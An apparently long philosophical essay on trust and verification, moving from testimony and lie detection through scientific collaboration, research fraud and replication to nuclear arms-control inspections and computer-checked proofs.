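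One reply is that laboratory lies differ from ordinary ones. In the laboratory, the liar often has little at stake, and the hearer usually can't ask questions or check the story. Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and colleagues (2002), in *How People Really Detect Lies*, asked 202 students to recall a lie they had uncovered. The students had mostly relied on what other people told them and on physical evidence, and uncovering the lie had often taken days or longer. This suggests that people do catch liars, but mainly through later confirmation rather than by watching their faces. Watching more carefully might not help much. Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, analysed the cues people use and concluded that accuracy is low mainly because liars give so few signs, not because people look for the wrong ones.

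Together these results count against the part of Fricker's demand that concerns a speaker's manner. They are weaker evidence against Kenyon's kind of reductionism, which relies on the circumstances. A passer-by who is in no hurry and has no stake in where the traveller goes has little reason to lie, and the traveller can take this into account without studying her expression.

Much then depends on how common lying is. Kim Serota, Timothy Levine and Franklin Boster (2010) asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. Sixty per cent said none, and about 5% told almost half of all the lies reported. If that is roughly right, believing people by default is a good policy in most encounters, as anti-reductionists would expect. A reductionist can also cite these figures as a positive reason for belief. But the survey is testimony too, so anyone who uses it to show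 that people generally tell the truth has to take the word of 1,000 strangers about how often they lie, which is the kind of circle that Coady described.

### Taking someone's word

Reductionists treat the stranger's statement as evidence, much like a footprint or a thermometer reading. Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, uses "evidentialism" for the wider view that testimony gives a reason for belief by providing evidence. Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think this misses what happens when one person tells another something. On their assurance view, the stranger gives the traveller a reason to believe her by freely taking responsibility for the truth of what she says. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust.

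Defenders of this view distinguish assurances from ordinary evidence. A fingerprint in an ice-cream shop is evidence that someone was there, whether or not that person meant to leave it. But nobody can give an assurance by accident, and it counts in favour of what the speaker says only because she offers it as a reason. They conclude that an assurance is not evidence, and that a hearer who treats it as evidence has ignored the speaker's offer.

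The view explains why refusing someone's testimony can insult them, as G. E. M. Anscombe and J. L. Austin both thought. Dormandy applies the point to a tourist who asks a local the way to the station. He may reasonably feel betrayed if her directions are bad, and she may take offence if he disbelieves her for no apparent reason. Dormandy adds that he trusts her to give directions that suit his needs, not just to say something true. A signpost can show him the right direction, but it can't consider his needs. The local should allow for road closures, warn him that the turning by the red postbox is easy to miss, and not send him the long way round past the café she owns.

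Lackey's main objection concerns eavesdroppers. Suppose a second traveller, unnoticed behind the first, also hears the directions. The stranger has assured only the first man, but both have heard the same words and know equally little about her. If one is justified in believing that the station is on the left, it is hard to see why the other isn't. The first man could answer anyone who doubted the directions by saying who had given them to him, and he, unlike the second, would have a complaint against her if he missed his train. But this difference concerns what she owes each of them, and it doesn't make the directions more likely to be correct for one than for the other.

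Another difficulty, raised by Paul Faulkner, is that on Moran's view the hearer can't tell whether the speaker's guarantee is genuine, since a swindler gives assurances as readily as anyone else. Dormandy suggests that Moran could answer by treating the speaker's reputation as security. The speaker entrusts the hearer with her good name when she tells him something, much as a museum visitor leaves a driving licence at the desk to borrow an audio guide. This would work well in a village or an office, but poorly at the crossroads, where the traveller doesn't know the woman's name and will be gone within the hour.

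*The Epistemology of Testimonial Trust* describes a dilemma for the view as a whole. If an assurance gives the hearer a reason to believe even when the speaker is unreliable, two people could create good reasons for belief simply by trusting each other. If it gives a reason only when she is reliable, that reason seems to come entirely from her reliability. Defenders could give assurance a smaller role, perhaps as one of Keren's pre-emptive reasons, which would discourage the traveller from seeking further evidence without adding to the evidence he already has. As it stands, the view explains his right to complain better than his right to believe.

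### Why a speaker would tell the truth

Faulkner starts from a conflict of interests, which he calls the problem of cooperation. Hearers want the truth, while speakers want to be believed because this gives them influence over what hearers think and do. A speaker would do best if people believed her and she remained free to say whatever suited her. Faulkner compares the hearer to the sender in a trust game. Believing a stranger instead of staying neutral is like passing her money, and is reasonable only if the hearer has some reason to expect a return. He concludes that hearers have no default entitlement to believe what they are told.

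Faulkner's solution is that trust itself can supply the reason. He distinguishes predictive trust, which is relying on people because one believes they will prove reliable, from affective trust, in which the trustor expects the other person to be moved by his dependence on her. The traveller presumes that the stranger can see he is lost and will tell him the truth because he is counting on her. Faulkner argues that this presumption makes it reasonable to believe her, and that it tends to be correct because people have absorbed a social norm of telling the truth to those who need information from them. McGeer and Pettit also held that open reliance can move a trustee, but Faulkner puts more weight on the norm than on any wish for the trustor's good opinion.

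In the symposium by Faulkner and colleagues, Hawley doubts that the trust game is a good model of believing what one is told. A sender who never passes any money keeps the full stake every time, while a person who never believed anyone would have very few beliefs. The sender also decides before the recipient has done anything, whereas a hearer decides after the speaker has made an assertion, which is itself some evidence about her. Hawley thinks these differences may favour a default entitlement to believe what one is told. She adds that the word "trust" suits conversation better than it suits the game, because a speaker who asserts something is asking to be believed.

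The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Mona Simion's objection that Faulkner's conclusion doesn't follow. Speakers may want to be believed and may put their own interests first, but still tell the truth by default because they can have their own reasons to. The woman at the crossroads, for example, may dislike saying false things. To rule this out, Faulkner would have to claim that speakers want *only* to be believed, which is a large claim about human psychology and needs evidence.

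Peter Graham accepts that people have absorbed a norm of truthfulness, but he thinks this makes the hearer's trust unnecessary. If speakers already want to inform people, the hearer has no standing reason for suspicion that trust would have to overcome. Graham thinks the speaker's trustworthiness solves the problem, and he compares such speakers to parents, who look after babies even though the babies are incapable of expecting it.

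Graham seems right about ordinary directions. Someone who expected no decency from anybody would probably get the same answer from the same woman. Faulkner could still say that visible dependence matters when a speaker is wavering, for instance between explaining a complicated route and pretending not to know it. But that claim about what moves speakers would need experiments to support it.

### Looking at a map

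The traveller could try to get more control by offering the stranger ten pounds to walk with him, payable at the station. She would then have a reason not to mislead him, but someone who didn't know the way would also have a reason to guess. He would probably do better to ask his question carefully. To answer "Which way is the station?" she has to draw on what she knows, whereas she might say yes to "Is the station this way?" out of politeness or hurry. In the same way, the bookkeeper would spoil the clerk's count if she told him what total to expect.

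He could also ask a second person. Suppose that nine in ten strangers point the right way, that wrong answers are split equally between the other two roads, and that their mistakes are independent. Of 1,000 travellers who each ask two people, 810 will get the right answer twice, five will get the same wrong answer twice, and 185 will get conflicting answers. When the two strangers agree, they are right about 99.4% of the time. Asking twice therefore helps far more than anyone could expect from studying a stranger's face. It would help less if the strangers' mistakes had a shared cause, such as both thinking of a station that closed last year.

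Suppose instead that he takes out a map and it shows the station on the left, which gives him some confirmation of what she told him. If he goes by the map alone, he no longer believes her in Moran's sense, and she might be a little offended if he unfolded it while she was still talking. But he still depends on testimony. He relies on a mapmaker he has never met, who relied on surveyors, so he is partway along Coady's chain from Alice to Bill.

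It is usually still worth checking the map. Many people have found their way with it, and they would soon complain if the publisher had put stations in the wrong place. The traveller therefore has better evidence than before, not just something different to depend on. But the map may be ten years old, while the woman with the shopping may have seen workmen close the footbridge that morning. If she sends him left and the map shows the route going right, he can't tell from the map's general accuracy which of them to believe today.

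When he turns the last corner and sees the platforms, he can confirm for himself that the directions were right. By then it is too late for that confirmation to guide him, and he must still rely on the departure board for information about his train.

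## The physics paper with 99 authors: results no single author can check

A scientist who doubts a colleague's measurement often cannot check it, even when both their names are on the paper, whereas a traveller who doubts a stranger's directions can follow them and see whether he reaches the station. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) builds an argument about knowledge around a physics paper with 99 authors, published in *Physical Review Letters* in 1983.

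The paper reported how readily high-energy light produces charmed particles, which contain a kind of quark called charm and decay almost at once. At the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, the team sent the light into a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid hydrogen in which charged particles leave trails that cameras photograph. William Bugg, one of the authors, told Hardwig how they had divided the work. Making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved charm. One group spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. If the others worked at the same rate, the whole project, which produced an article of three and a half pages, took about 280 person-years.

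Besides lacking time to check everything, the authors had different specialities. All were experimentalists, but many would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the article. A few people who had worked closely on the data wrote a draft. Everyone could object when the team met to argue about the analysis, but anyone who did still had to take most of the work on trust. It would also have made no sense for one physicist to do everything alone, even one who lived long enough, because Bugg expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years.

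### Hardwig's argument

Philosophers have usually held that to know something of this kind, a person must have evidence that it is true. Hardwig argues that this view conflicts with the way teams do research. His argument has four premises:

1. Whoever knows such a result must possess the evidence for it.
2. The evidence for a result like the charm measurement is spread among many people, and none of them has all of it or could acquire it.
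3. Having good reason to think that a colleague has evidence for something is not the same as having evidence for it oneself.
4. Research teams do produce knowledge, since otherwise much of modern science would not count as knowledge.

If the last three premises are true, no individual meets the condition in the first premise. So either a person can know "vicariously", on trust and without having the evidence, or only the group knows.

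Hardwig illustrates the structure with five people, A to E, and four statements, m, n, o and p. The table adds a simplified version of the physics.

| Person | Contributes | Takes from others |
|---|---|---|
| A | m: the cameras can pick out tracks this short | Nothing |
| B | n: how much light entered the chamber | Nothing |
| C | If m, then o: the 47 events really involve charm | m, from A |
| D | If n and o, then p: light produces charm at this rate | n, from B, and o, from C |
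| E | Nothing | p, from D |

D announces the rate without having tested the cameras or measured the light. C could not supply all the evidence that the 47 events are real, because A has part of it. E could be a physicist elsewhere who cites the paper. Hardwig regards most footnotes that cite other work as appeals to authority, so even experts are laymen much of the time in their own fields.

The third premise is the most doubtful. When B discovers that A has evidence for a result, B's own position improves, because a result that a careful colleague accepts is more likely to be true than one about which B has heard nothing. Hardwig is still right that B's discovery doesn't strengthen the case for the result as a whole, and that a chain of people vouching for one another must end with someone who has looked at the evidence. Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, report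 that critics such as Jonathan Adler and Elizabeth Fricker emphasize this indirect evidence, which includes other people's confirmation, a colleague's record of honesty and competence, and the success of experts' predictions. With enough of it, each physicist may know the result without relying on blind trust.

Boaz Miller defends Hardwig by comparing two cases. In both, a scientist has the same excellent grounds for trusting a colleague, but the colleague's evidence is proper in the first case and defective in the second. The scientist gains knowledge only in the first. Since the scientist's own evidence is the same in both, Miller concludes that the colleague possesses part of what justifies the belief. This doesn't seem to follow. Two people may have equally good grounds for trusting their thermometers, and only the one whose thermometer works learns the temperature, but nobody concludes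 that the thermometer possesses evidence. The comparison does show that D's knowledge depends on how well A tested the cameras, however thoroughly D has looked into A's reputation. Hardwig says in a footnote that most of his other points need only this dependence.

### Whether a group can know

Hardwig left readers to choose between the two conclusions, though he suspected that most would find group knowledge easier to accept. Group knowledge preserves the idea that a knower understands the result and has the evidence for it. D could then rightly say "we know the rate" but not "I know the rate".

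Others have asked what makes people into a group that can know things. Alexander Bird thinks division of labour is enough, and he counts the whole scientific community as a single knower because scientists depend so heavily on one another's theories, instruments and software. K. Brad Wray thinks only research teams are that interdependent. Karin Knorr-Cetina studied the large experiments at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and found that physicists there tended to trust "the experiment", meaning the people, equipment and procedure together. Ronald Giere replied that an experiment has no consciousness or intentions, and that people can share the work of finding something out without creating another being that knows it.

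Giere's objection is a good argument against treating the experiment as a mind, but "we know" may mean much less than that. Members of a group can also know what the group knows. Pritchard, in his *reply to commentaries on 'Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge'*, says that several members of a team will usually gain the knowledge that their collaboration produces.

Even if the group knows the result, D still has to rely on trust. The group has the evidence only in the sense that its members have pieces of it, and these pieces support the result only if members report them correctly. If A fabricated the camera test, the group has no more evidence than D has.

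### Prudence or good character

In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that knowledge of this kind therefore rests on colleagues' moral character as well as their competence. A must be truthful, careful and honest with himself about what he doesn't know. If A tidies up awkward readings, D can't rely on his results, however brilliant a physicist he is.

Michel Blais had proposed in 1987 that self-interest could also keep scientists honest. He compared research to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better in any single round by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. A player can keep the other honest by playing tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. Scientists who reward reliable colleagues and punish unreliable ones would likewise make honesty prudent, whatever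 anyone's character.

A variation on the game shows how much this depends on catching the cheat. Suppose two researchers each gain 3 points from an honest exchange, and one who passes off invented data as real gains 5. After each exchange, there is a 90% chance that they will deal with each other again. If one catches the other cheating, cooperation ends for good and later exchanges bring each of them only 1 point. They can expect ten exchanges on average, so honesty earns each of them 30 points. A cheat whose partner always notices gets 5 points and can then expect 9 more, for a total of 14. But if the partner notices invented data only a tenth of the time, someone who keeps cheating can expect about 31 points. With these figures, honesty earns more than cheating only if the partner has more than a one-in-nine chance of noticing each time.

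Hardwig replied to Blais that institutions often fail to punish fraud, or punish it ineffectively. In 1985 he had been more hopeful, writing that bad faith mattered less among peers because they would detect it. Frost-Arnold (2013), in *Moral trust & scientific collaboration*, adds that the game fits only some collaborations. A researcher may ask a stranger for information once and never deal with them again. Others never learn that a colleague has let them down, and a graduate student who does find out may be unable to retaliate. Scientists who share their work also risk having a colleague steal their ideas. Frost-Arnold concludes that where self-interest gives too little protection, it can be rational to trust colleagues' moral motives. Her dissertation, *The Epistemological Importance of Trust in Science* (2008), supports this with the example of the early twentieth-century fruit-fly geneticists,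 whose achievements she attributes partly to their trust in one another.

This is a strong reply to the claim that sanctions explain all collaboration, but it is less clear that powerless scientists are always right to trust. A student who gives a supervisor a promising idea may have good evidence of the supervisor's character, perhaps from former students, or may have no alternative.

Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, grants that scientists usually trust one another but denies that they have to. On his account, trusting a colleague's report means assuming that the colleague has good reasons for it, while relying on the colleague means assuming only that they are able to have good reasons and are trying to. (This is weaker than reliance in Holton's sense, which involves planning on success.) Baseball managers rely on their best hitters in Machery's sense, although even Ty Cobb,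 one of the best hitters in history, got a hit in only about 37% of his attempts. Similarly, a scientist can act on a colleague's report while suspending judgement about whether it is right.

That may suit a scientist deciding which idea to pursue, but it works less well for a team that wants to publish a number. If a result needs ten independent contributions and each is 95% likely to be sound, there is only about a 60% chance that they all are. If the contributors merely might be right, D would have almost nothing to announce. Machery's kind of reliance also assumes that colleagues are trying to report on good grounds, and a person who fabricates data is not. He discusses a senior scientist who publicised exciting findings before discovering that a postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory had made up the data. She wrote that after seeing his first results she had "stopped reviewing his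 original data". Machery sensibly advises her to rely on people only when there are genuine signs of their competence and intentions, but she would presumably have said that she already had such signs.

### A fraud in physics

Between 1998 and 2001, Jan Hendrik Schön, a young physicist at Bell Labs in New Jersey, published spectacular results, many of them about transistors made from organic materials. Bell Labs later asked a committee led by the physicist Malcolm Beasley to investigate. The committee's September 2002 report found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it considered and cleared all his co-authors.

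Schön's co-authors worked with him, and some had supplied the materials, so they could have checked a good deal by asking to watch a measurement or see the original readings. According to the committee, none of them had witnessed any of the most important results. By the time the committee asked for evidence, Schön had deleted nearly all his raw data, supposedly because his computer was short of memory, and no working devices remained.

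Several other laboratories tried to make the devices and failed, but this didn't expose Schön. Harry Collins found in his study of experimenters that published papers leave out much of the skill an experiment needs, and that physicists who doubt a result may want to see for themselves that a colleague has that skill. A laboratory that couldn't reproduce Schön's work might therefore conclude that he was better at it. His position at Bell Labs probably also helped him avoid suspicion. Miller and Freiman mention that scientists treat a prestigious affiliation as a sign of credibility, especially when a claim would otherwise look suspect.

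Physicists outside Bell Labs exposed Schön in 2002 when they noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments had identical random noise. Real noise would not repeat this way. Any attentive reader could have made the comparison without controlling anything Schön did or knowing how to build a transistor. But the graphs could show only that something was wrong with the papers, not whether such devices were possible.

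### Repeating the experiment

Checking an experimental result means doing the experiment again, and Hardwig observed that scientists rarely do this unless the result is important and something about it seems fishy. Since then, several large projects have systematically repeated published work. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration reported on its attempts to replicate 100 psychology studies. Ninety-seven per cent of the original studies had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the replications did, and the effects in the replications were on average about half as large. In 2025, the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported on 47 biomedical experiments that a network of laboratories in Brazil had repeated. Between 15% and 45% of them replicated, depending on which of five criteria the researchers applied.

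These figures don't measure dishonesty. Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their experiments detect 80% of the true ones, and by chance 5% of the false ones also appear to succeed. If they publish only the successes, they will report 80 true findings and 45 false ones. If other laboratories then repeat all 125 experiments once, with the same chances of error, about 64 of the true findings and two of the false ones will succeed again. Only 53% replicate, although nobody has cheated. A finding that replicates is about 97% likely to be true, compared with 64% before. But 16 of the 59 findings that fail are also true, and it would be unjust to treat a failed replication as proof of misconduct.

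Harsher punishment for fraud would not improve these numbers, because the example involves no fraud. Sanctions change scientists' incentives, while replication tests their reported results, so each can succeed where the other fails. If a researcher invents data for a hypothesis that happens to be true, honest replications will tend to support it, and the researcher may gain a reputation for brilliance. Someone would have to look at the original records to discover the fraud.

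Replication can also strengthen sanctions, since a researcher who expects others to repeat an experiment has more reason not to invent one. The effect will be small if a failed replication is easy to blame on chance or lack of skill. Repeating the charm measurement exactly would have cost millions of dollars and might have reproduced any mistake in the method. The better technique that Bugg expected from another group would have been a more useful check, just as the bookkeeper learns more by adding a column in a different way. Bugg and his colleagues could have used this check without controlling the other group's work, but they would have had to take its word for most of what it did.

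## Nuclear inspections: confirming what one does not control

When two governments agree to limit their nuclear weapons, each knows that the other might gain by cheating, whereas a physicist who relies on another laboratory's result can usually assume that the people there want the right answer. Neither government can make the other comply, so the most either can hope for is to find out about a violation. A government that discovers one can protest, or leave the treaty and build more weapons of its own, but no court or police force will remove the other side's missiles.

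President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. At the ceremony Reagan quoted a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", and Gorbachev remarked that Reagan repeated it at every meeting. The proverb sounds contradictory to anyone who thinks that monitoring excludes trust, but neither government needed to trust the other in Baier's sense. Each had to rely on the other's missiles being gone, and wanted better evidence of this than the other's word.

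### Destroying missiles under the INF Treaty

The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. As the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains, the ban covered conventional as well as nuclear missiles, but not those fired from ships or aircraft.

A summary by the U.S. Department of Defense describes how the two sides checked on each other. Each declared its missiles and updated the figures every six months. Inspectors checked the first declarations against what they found at the sites, watched crews destroy the missiles, and later returned to the closed bases. They also kept a permanent watch at one missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned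 SS-20, so the Americans needed to tell the two apart as missiles left the factory.

Both governments also used "national technical means", chiefly satellites. The information these gathered didn't depend on the other side's declarations, so it was unlikely to be distorted by errors or lies in them.

According to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the United States eliminated 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, for a total of 2,692. Encyclopedia.com's page *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* reports more than 230 on-site inspections in the first year. The cover of Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (2019) shows the American and Soviet team chiefs signing a joint report in May 1991, after the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20 missiles.

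Inspectors who watched a Soviet crew destroy a missile knew that it would never fly, whatever the Soviet government later decided, whereas the parents who filmed their babysitter for one evening still had to guess about the next. But the inspectors could be sure only about the missiles they were shown, and the Soviet Union could have left others off its list.

The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect expired in 2001, after only thirteen years. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied it. In January 2019 Russian officers displayed the missile's launch container and said the missile could fly no further than 480 kilometres, just short of the banned range. Observers could not determine the missile's range by looking at its container. The United States left the treaty that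 August, which was the main sanction it had.

### Counting warheads under New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, posed a different problem from the INF Treaty because it limited long-range weapons without abolishing them. A single INF missile after the deadline would have been a violation, but whether a missile was legal under New START depended on how many others there were.

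According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), each side could have at most 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads counted on them, and 800 missile launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. Each side gave the other its totals twice a year, including the number of warheads at each base, and also had to report when a missile moved in or out of service.

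Each side could make 18 inspections a year. The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) divides these into ten "Type One" visits to places with deployed weapons and eight "Type Two" visits to places with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, a Type One inspection worked as follows:

1. The hosts declared how many re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, were on each deployed missile at the base.
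2. The inspectors chose one of the missiles.
3. The hosts opened it, and the inspectors counted. As the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* mentions, the hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles, so the inspectors could count them without seeing what they looked like.

The hosts had to declare their figures before the inspectors chose which missile to check. If the inspectors had chosen first, the hosts could have told the truth about that missile and lied about the rest. Instead, any false figure might be the one the inspectors checked. The State Department says this risk can deter false declarations, so the inspections gave each side a little control over the other as well as a way to confirm its declarations.

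### What a sample can find

Inspectors can't look everywhere, so how much they learn depends on the size of their sample. Suppose that a country declares 100 sites, that five of them hide a violation, and that inspectors visit 18 at random. The first violation escapes if it is at one of the 82 sites that nobody visits. If it does, 81 of the other 99 sites are also unvisited, so the second escapes with a probability of 81/99, and so on:

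chance of missing all five = (82 × 81 × 80 × 79 × 78) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.36

The inspectors therefore find at least one violation about 64% of the time. The table gives this probability for other numbers of violations, and for three years of inspections with a fresh sample each year.

| Where the violations are | Found within one year | Found within three years |
|---|---|---|
| At 1 of the 100 declared sites | 18% | 45% |
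| At 5 of the 100 declared sites | 64% | 95% |
| At 10 of the 100 declared sites | 88% | More than 99% |
| At a site missing from the list | 0% | 0% |

Real inspectors had only 35 Russian sites to cover, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, compared with 70 in four countries under the earlier START I treaty. If only one site had a violation and all 18 visits went to different sites, inspectors would have a 51% chance of visiting it.

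But these figures are correct only if inspectors who visit a site always notice a violation there. Under New START, inspectors at a missile base opened one missile. If the five sites in violation were missile bases where a tenth of the missiles carried more warheads than declared, inspectors visiting one of them would find the violation only one time in ten. The chance of finding any violation in a year would fall from 64% to about 9%.

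The most serious case is the last row of the table, where inspectors visit all 100 sites. They would be certain to find a violation at any of them but would have no chance of finding one elsewhere. A government that plans to cheat can work this out, so thorough inspection of declared sites gives it a reason to hide weapons somewhere else. Pushing weapons off the declared sites still has some use, because a secret missile base needs roads, fences and crews, which satellites may notice. But the search then extends beyond the list because of the satellites rather than the inspectors.

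### After the inspections stopped

The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts that the two governments agreed to halt inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. The inspections never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's verification and stopped sending data. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) reports that President Vladimir Putin cited British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to bring about Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and began to withhold its own data. Russia said it would still keep to the numerical limits.

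American officials then had a promise they could not check properly. In its January 2025 report, the State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits during 2024. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it slightly. This difference in confidence is about what one would expect from satellites, which can show new missile fields but not one more warhead under a nose cone. The department also conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all its uncertainty.

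If Russia was in fact keeping its promise, stopping inspections hurt Russia too, because a government can't show that it is honest if it doesn't let anyone look.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. President Donald Trump said instead that the two countries should negotiate a new treaty, and his administration wants China to take part in the talks. On 11 February Russian officials said they would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. Six days later, a senior American official denied that there was even an informal agreement, according to RFE/RL's *New START*.

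In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal arms-control talks, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). A week after the meeting, Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026) reported that a Kremlin aide said there were no plans yet for separate three-way consultations on nuclear risks.

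The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that all three countries might one day voluntarily accept the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach anyway. It warns that such a deal could become unstable without formal verification. That seems right, at least if any of them nears the limit, because the others would then have the same doubt the State Department had about Russia in 2024.

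### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

A future treaty might require countries to dismantle the warheads themselves. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the object in front of them was a warhead, since a government could hand over dummies and keep the real ones. But any measurement detailed enough to identify a warhead is likely to reveal how it works, and no government will allow that.

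Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston (2014), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, proposed a way round this based on the zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography that lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Inspectors would compare the object with a warhead already accepted as genuine by firing neutrons through both and counting how many come out at each point on the far side.

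Ordinarily these counts would form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the hosts secretly load the detectors with the negative of that picture before the test. If a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one point and 700 at another, the hosts preload 700 counts at the first point and 300 at the second. After the test, every point reads about 1,000, so the inspectors see a blank image. A dummy that let 500 neutrons through at both points would produce readings of 1,200 and 800.

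Random variation could still reveal the design, because a count of 300 neutrons fluctuates less than a count of 700. The hosts therefore randomise the preloaded counts too, so that the totals vary equally everywhere.

The hosts could try to cheat by preparing one set of detectors to match a dummy. To guard against this, the inspectors decide at random which set to use on which object. If the doctored set ends up behind the genuine warhead, the picture isn't blank, which reveals the cheating. Cheating has a one-in-two chance of going undetected in a single round, but only about a 3% chance over five. The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations. Two years later, Sébastien Philippe, working with Glaser, Goldston and Francesco d'Errico, demonstrated the method on arrangements of small metal cubes.

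Much still depends on trust. The comparison is worthless if the reference warhead is a fake. Inspectors could take one from a missile they choose, assuming that no country would put dummies on the weapons it relies on to deter attack, but this is an inference about motives, not a measurement. Someone must also guard the objects between the test and the dismantling. Both sides have to accept the equipment, although the hosts will fear that it records too much and the inspectors will fear that someone has rigged it. As with the babysitter's camera, some of the trust shifts to the equipment. Even a perfect test of every warhead presented would not detect undeclared warheads stored elsewhere.

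### O'Neill on audit

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill made a general argument of this kind in her BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust* (2002). British governments had subjected doctors, teachers and police officers to more and more targets, league tables and audits in the hope of restoring public trust. O'Neill argued that these measures could not remove the need for trust, because people who rely on an audit have to trust the auditors, or whoever audits them. Adding more layers of auditors doesn't help unless the last one is trustworthy.

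O'Neill also thought that audits often did harm. Their designers tend to choose indicators that are easy to measure and control, which gives professionals a reason to improve the indicators even when the work suffers. A school, for example, can raise its results by steering pupils towards easier examinations. Like Baier, O'Neill warned that people can damage trust by examining what it rests on.

Arms control gives some support to her point about measurement. New START counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many, so a government could add weapons to its bombers without raising its official count. The negotiators accepted this because bombers take hours to arrive and are poor weapons for a surprise attack. But the treaty also left out short-range nuclear weapons, warheads in storage, and new Russian systems such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Two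 governments could meet every limit and still compete to build the weapons it left out.

Her worry about the roots seems less relevant here. An audit may insult a conscientious teacher, but the United States and the Soviet Union had little goodwill to spoil in 1987. The inspections were also reciprocal, so neither side could easily take them as a judgement on its character.

O'Neill favoured a form of accountability she called intelligent, in which independent people with enough time and experience judge the work itself and report on it. Inspectors who spend days at a missile base and sign a joint report with their hosts are closer to this than people who compile league tables. She also argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that making everything public doesn't prevent deception. Glaser and his colleagues' method fits this argument well, because it makes deception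 harder while protecting a secret.

### What a clean record is worth

In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), O'Neill argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, not simply more trust, and that placing trust well requires evidence of others' honesty, competence and reliability. The best argument for inspections is that they provide such evidence. A government that declares its weapons, lets foreign inspectors choose which declarations to test, and passes year after year gives them evidence that promises alone could not. Because the government doesn't know which missile the inspectors will open, this record is also better evidence than good conduct under constant watch.

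Clean inspections are less reassuring if the list of declared sites may be incomplete. Suppose a government initially sees a 20% chance that the other side is cheating, and that any cheating would be at five of 100 declared sites. With 18 random visits a year, one clean year lowers the chance to about 8%, and three clean years lower it to about 1%. Now suppose a cheat would be equally likely to use the declared sites or an undeclared one. Three clean years then lower the chance only to about 12%, and further clean years can never bring it below 11%.

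To be more certain, the inspecting government needs evidence from outside the other side's list of declared sites, such as from satellites, defectors or a right to visit undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. No member did so in the first 25 years, perhaps because a government that demanded a visit and found nothing would have made a serious accusation it could not support.

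## Computer-checked proofs: confirming a result without trusting its author

Weapons inspectors can never be sure that their hosts have told them about every site, but a published proof should leave nothing out, so a reader who checks every step doesn't have to trust the author. This works only if somebody can read the whole proof. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof that nobody could read in full.

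### A proof too long to survey

Appel and Haken had proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries with a common border look alike. Alfred Kempe had published an earlier proof in 1879, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found the mistake in it. Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. They also showed that a map containing any of these arrangements can't be the smallest, so no map needs five colours. A computer checked the arrangements one by one, which took more than 1,000 hours, and nobody could repeat its work by hand.

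The American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians who accepted the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had changed what they meant by a proof. Until then, a proof had been something a mathematician could survey, reading it from beginning to end and seeing that it was right. People who believe the computer did its part correctly rely instead on evidence about machines and programs, much as a physicist relies on evidence about an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that we know the theorem partly by a kind of experiment, which makes mathematics partly empirical. He imagined Martians whose greatest mathematician, Simon, begins to announce results too long for the others to check. They come to accept "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought we have better grounds for trusting computers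 than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but he regarded both as appeals to authority.

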